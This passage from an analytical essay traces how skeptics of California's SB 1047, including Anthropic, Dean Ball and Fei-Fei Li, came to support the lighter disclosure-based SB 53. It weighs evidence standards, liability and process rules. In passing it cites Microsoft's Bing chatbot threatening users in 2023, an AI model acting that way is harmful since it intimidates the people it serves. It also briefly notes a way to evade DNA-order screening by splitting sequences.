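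Wiener built SB 53 on the group's recommendations. In July 2025, the Assembly committee's staff finally addressed the skeptics' argument in their analysis of the bill. They wrote that critics believed the evidence was "still too limited to justify regulation", and answered with the passage on the evidence dilemma from the *International AI Safety Report*. That passage describes the drawbacks of both acting early and waiting, so it does not settle which is better. The committee's real answer was that the bill required much less than SB 1047 had.

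| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 text with the committee's proposed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with at least $100 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety protocol | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Must describe what the developer does, with no set standard |
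| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Legal, but the developer must publish its reasons |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer must disclose whether it can |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |

The July text defined a dangerous capability to include "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a biological weapon, and a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Two of its less noticed clauses addressed old complaints about SB 1047. One let a developer explain how it excluded some models from its protocol because they posed no material catastrophic risk. This partly restored the exemption that the committee had abolished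 a year earlier, but relied on public disclosure instead of a legal test. The other required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create a substantial catastrophic risk. This met Newsom's worry about small models only in part, since it would have produced a warning and a proposal but no automatic duties.

The Assembly then changed the bill so much that the committee had to hear it again on September 11, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). After the bill passed, Senator Scott Wiener's office listed its main requirements. The largest companies would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions, and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They could not punish employees who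 revealed serious risks. The list does not include audits, and the office stressed that the bill created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

SB 53 closely follows the first reply, because it applies to whatever the largest developers build next, even if no model has yet caused harm. It also draws on the second, since legislators who think the existing tests show too little can require companies to provide more evidence. Some of the bill's supporters recommended it for that reason. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said the bill would help supply "the evidence we need to make informed policy decisions about AI". Casper and his colleagues had proposed similar regulation, designed to produce evidence.

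Between Newsom's veto and his signature a year later, the bill changed along with the evidence, so the signature doesn't show that better evidence changed his mind. If a lack of evidence had been his main objection, stronger evidence should have made him more willing to accept duties like those he had vetoed, but he signed much lighter ones. A defender of the governor could answer that precautionary warnings from two companies justified only a modest law. Either way, the burden of the duties mattered at least as much as the state of the science.

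The behavior of the bill's opponents supports the same conclusion. The chamber had been in "strong opposition" to SB 1047, but in July 2025 its coalition opposed SB 53 only "unless amended", although the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress remained opposed outright. An Assembly committee passed the bill 12–0. The Senate had voted for it 37–0, but on a text that predated the July amendments, so that vote is weaker evidence. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, which at least shows that support for regulating frontier models extended beyond California.

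In their third reply, advocates had promised a rule that would place a light burden on developers of harmless models and a heavy one on developers of dangerous models. California instead lightened the duties on both. A developer must publish its protocol and results whether its tests find nothing or find that a model could help to make a biological weapon. The July text also required a developer whose tests found such a risk to explain publicly why it was releasing the model.

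## Which skeptics moved, and why

Several people who had doubted or opposed SB 1047 came to support the lighter bill. Very little on the public record suggests that evidence about biology changed their minds.

### Anthropic's two letters

Of the skeptics, Anthropic had to change its position the least. On July 23, 2024, it told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support SB 1047 as written, but would if legislators made all the changes it listed (Anthropic 2024). It already accepted the advocates' first reply, writing that most existing systems could not cause a catastrophe but that the trend made it very likely that systems in the near future could. It also thought that companies lacked enough incentive to manage the danger by themselves.

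The changes Anthropic wanted show that it doubted at least half of the third reply. It had applied its own if-then policy to two product launches, and considered the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model. This supports the claim that testing is cheap. But Anthropic worried about a state agency deciding whether the tests and safeguards were good enough, and suing before anyone had been harmed. Its own leaders had spent months drafting their policy, and the first launch still exposed many ambiguities in it. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that officials would be wrong about what worked. It therefore asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, and to allow enforcement before any harm only if a catastrophe was imminent or a company had no safety plan, ignored its plan or lied about it.

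Anthropic wanted to rely on deterrence instead. A company would publish a safety plan of its own design and share liability if defects in the plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic thought this should appeal to "honest skeptics", who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril". This improves on the professors' "science fiction" argument, because a skeptic who was right would pay for little more than writing the plan. But deterrence is weak against the largest harms. If a hypothetical company worth $50 billion helped cause a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, it could pay for at most 5 percent of the damage.

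Wiener told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that his August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and feared that the mandatory audits might stray from the core safety questions. Its view of the danger was much the same as four weeks earlier, so the change in the bill explains its shift. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a law that would make its rivals adopt the kind of policy it already had.

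A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description of SB 1047 was harsher than the one in its August letter, where Anthropic had called the required protocols flexible and noted that companies could choose the details. In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic also accepted a good deal less than it had once thought necessary. Its letter had listed three essentials for any such law, including an incentive stronger than publicity, and warned that without one a company could announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 created no new liability for harm, and amendments cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

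### Dean Ball

Ball remained a prominent critic of SB 1047 after the amendments that satisfied Anthropic, and he debated the revised bill on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. In 2025 he supported SB 53, telling TechCrunch in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* that it was a "victory for reasonable voices".

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for the 80,000 Hours podcast that September, attributes Ball's change of view to the new abilities of "reasoning models" such as o1. If Wiblin is right, Ball would be the clearest case of a skeptic persuaded by evidence. But Ball's own statements suggest that the content of the bill mattered at least as much.

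Ball had backed transparency long before SB 53. In October 2024 he told Lawfare that openness about safety plans was "just a good idea in general" and one of the smarter ideas to come out of SB 1047. That same month, 17 days after the SB 1047 veto, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They still disagreed about whether SB 1047 had been a good bill, but they agreed that companies should tell the public when a model reached a major new capability, publish the goals they trained models to follow, and explain why they thought their models would not cause a catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve these explanations. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers, which they thought the final text of SB 1047 had come close to getting right.

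SB 53 resembled Ball and Kokotajlo's transparency proposal much more than it resembled the bill Ball had opposed. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was about a month old when they wrote the proposal, so it may have influenced Ball. But they argued for transparency on the grounds that the public didn't know what companies were building and that transparency was less likely to do harm. They did not claim that anyone had shown models to be dangerous.

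His view of biological weapons seems to have shifted only slightly. In the 2024 essay where he called the risk a bit overrated, he also conceded that AI could surely give "some motivated group meaningful uplift". In 2025 he called bioweapons research with AI "a real threat model, obviously", and told 80,000 Hours that misuse risks "do exist and are real". He mocked the idea that holding the terrorist liable for a pandemic was enough, and thought AI companies had some responsibility to reduce well-known dangers.

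He mostly preferred defenses outside the models. At the White House in 2025, he had helped update the federal framework for screening DNA orders. He admitted that an attacker could get around a rule covering sequences of more than 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, by ordering pieces of 49 and joining them. He expected intelligence agencies and disease surveillance to catch some of what screening missed. Each layer would be imperfect, but he thought a government determined to stop every misuse of open-weight models would have to intrude massively on private life.

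Ball had also set himself a rough test in 2024. He wrote that if AI was improving exponentially, the next generation of models should begin to show catastrophic potential. If they did not, he saw little reason to change the law much. The result in 2025 was ambiguous because the developers had raised their ratings only as a precaution, and supporting a modest law is a reasonable response to that ambiguity. He told Wiblin that governments could "do small things now" but did not yet know enough to do ambitious ones, and that early rules might commit society to the wrong approach.

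He thought one of those wrong approaches was to regulate models by the computing power used to train them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. SB 53 partly adopted this approach by adding a revenue test, which TechCrunch put at $500 million by the time it interviewed Wiener. Ball told Transformer, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, that there was about a 75 percent chance Newsom would sign the bill by the end of September. Newsom signed it on September 29. Ball has since announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he is joining the company to build a team on frontier AI policy, which is relevant to how readers weigh his future statements.

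### Fei-Fei Li and the standard of evidence

Transformer lists Li among the opponents of SB 1047. On September 24, 2024, five days before the veto, she and 16 other researchers set out an alternative in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that if legislators wanted "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk across many dangers, including biological ones. They warned that acting without clearly understanding a risk might do more harm than good.

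Bommasani and colleagues agreed with the safety advocates on much, though their proposal sounds like a case for waiting. They accepted that the models of the day might not be capable of devastating harm, but thought that much more powerful and risky ones were likely to arrive soon, which is the main premise of the first reply. They wanted an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of actual misuse, and a "blueprint" that matched possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific ability, with policies for responding to them.

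A writer in Transformer pointed out that this blueprint closely resembled if-then commitments. He thought it was too early for the law to dictate what such commitments contained, but that it should make companies adopt and keep them, and he gave SB 1047 as an example. He also challenged people who demanded evidence to name the findings that would justify action. Bommasani and colleagues had left this to later meetings, so a legislator could not tell from their proposal whether a trial of novices would be enough, or how large an effect it would have to find.

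Casper and colleagues wrote the longer reply in February 2025. They thought the proposal's milestones, such as a list of risks and a list of possible policies, were easy to agree with but too vague to act on. Their deeper objection was that a high standard of evidence favors whatever is easiest to study and whatever companies choose to reveal. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Past success can also mislead, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch.

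Companies may have a reason not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about putting risks in writing, because an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury. A company that tests for biological uplift and finds some may be in a worse legal position than one that never tested. If so, waiting for evidence before passing a law can discourage companies from producing that evidence.

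Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a model, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how the developer goes about it, much like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but they argue that process rules, such as requirements to assess risks, record safeguards and report incidents, are more useful the less anyone knows.

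SB 1047's protocols and audits were mostly process rules, while its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive. On this view, the null results of January 2024 counted against the ban and in favor of the audits. Judging the provisions separately is more helpful than asking whether there was enough evidence for the whole bill.

The distinction is less clear in practice. One of the 15 goals that Casper and colleagues propose would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. Lawyers could then turn a process rule into a standard of conduct, which is much of what SB 1047's opponents feared. Casper and colleagues answer that if disclosures lead to tougher laws, it will be because the information persuaded people. That answer works for legislation but not for lawsuits, because a jury deciding a case after a disaster is not debating policy. They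 also don't specify how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, a question Bommasani and colleagues had also left open.

Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the 17 signatories, including Li, had not disclosed ties to AI businesses. The proposal later included a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers deserved to know about the ties, though they do not refute the argument. By July 2025 Li and most of the others were disclosing such ties and recommending that governments require large AI companies to reveal more about their safety practices and test results.

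Li's position therefore seems to have changed less than the bills did. At least five signatories of the 2024 proposal, including Li and first author Rishi Bommasani, worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Li and her co-leads reported that the evidence on biological and other weapons had grown. But when they welcomed SB 53 in a statement published by the Governor of California (2025), they praised it for moving toward "trust but verify", the principle in their report. Transparency had already been one of her group's priorities before the veto.

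### Those who held their ground

ITIF does not appear to have revised its April 2024 judgment that chatbots had not made biological attacks significantly easier. The Active Site trial gave some support to that judgment in the case of novices. ITIF's account of experts retreating from their warnings now looks less accurate, since developers expressed more worry in their own assessments in 2025 and 2026.

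Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar argument in December 2024. In the passage that Casper and colleagues quote, he wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". He was right that much of the discussion rested on hypotheticals. But outsiders need companies' cooperation to measure those risks well, for example to test a model with its safeguards removed. Existing law gave companies little reason to cooperate.

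Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on marginal risk, raise a more basic doubt in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. They argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) "is not meaningful", because there is no past data against which to check the estimate. The same problem largely applies to the chance that AI will lead to a pandemic, but less to uplift, which researchers can measure repeatedly. For example, the forecasters who had expected too much of Active Site's chatbot users learned from the results that their estimates were too high.

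Their doubt about forecasts is also compatible with wanting more information. Narayanan signed the 2024 proposal, which predicted riskier models and called for early warning. In July 2025 he, Li and others listed AI-assisted biological attacks among the risks with partial but possibly growing evidence. That position is much less alarmed than the advocates', but it is no longer a claim that there is nothing to regulate.

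### Why disclosure was easier to accept than liability

Skeptics and advocates can both expect to gain from disclosure, since skeptics can cite tests that find nothing and advocates can cite tests that find a danger. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* made this argument, suggesting that published safety frameworks and test results could help legislators decide whether they needed further rules. Liability doesn't offer skeptics a similar benefit, because it is useful only if a catastrophe is possible, and those who doubt that still have to worry about mistaken verdicts and legal fees.

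Companies can also predict the cost of disclosure more easily than the outcome of a lawsuit. They know roughly what it takes to publish a document, and TechCrunch noted that many AI companies were already publishing safety reports, though inconsistently.

But disclosure also drew more agreement because it required less of companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quoted Li and her co-leads on the growing evidence to argue that "mere transparency is insufficient". A company can comply with a disclosure law by publishing an honest account of weak safeguards. Ball could support SB 53 as a small step that left other options open, and advocates could support it as the start of something stricter, even though they had not agreed on how dangerous the models were.
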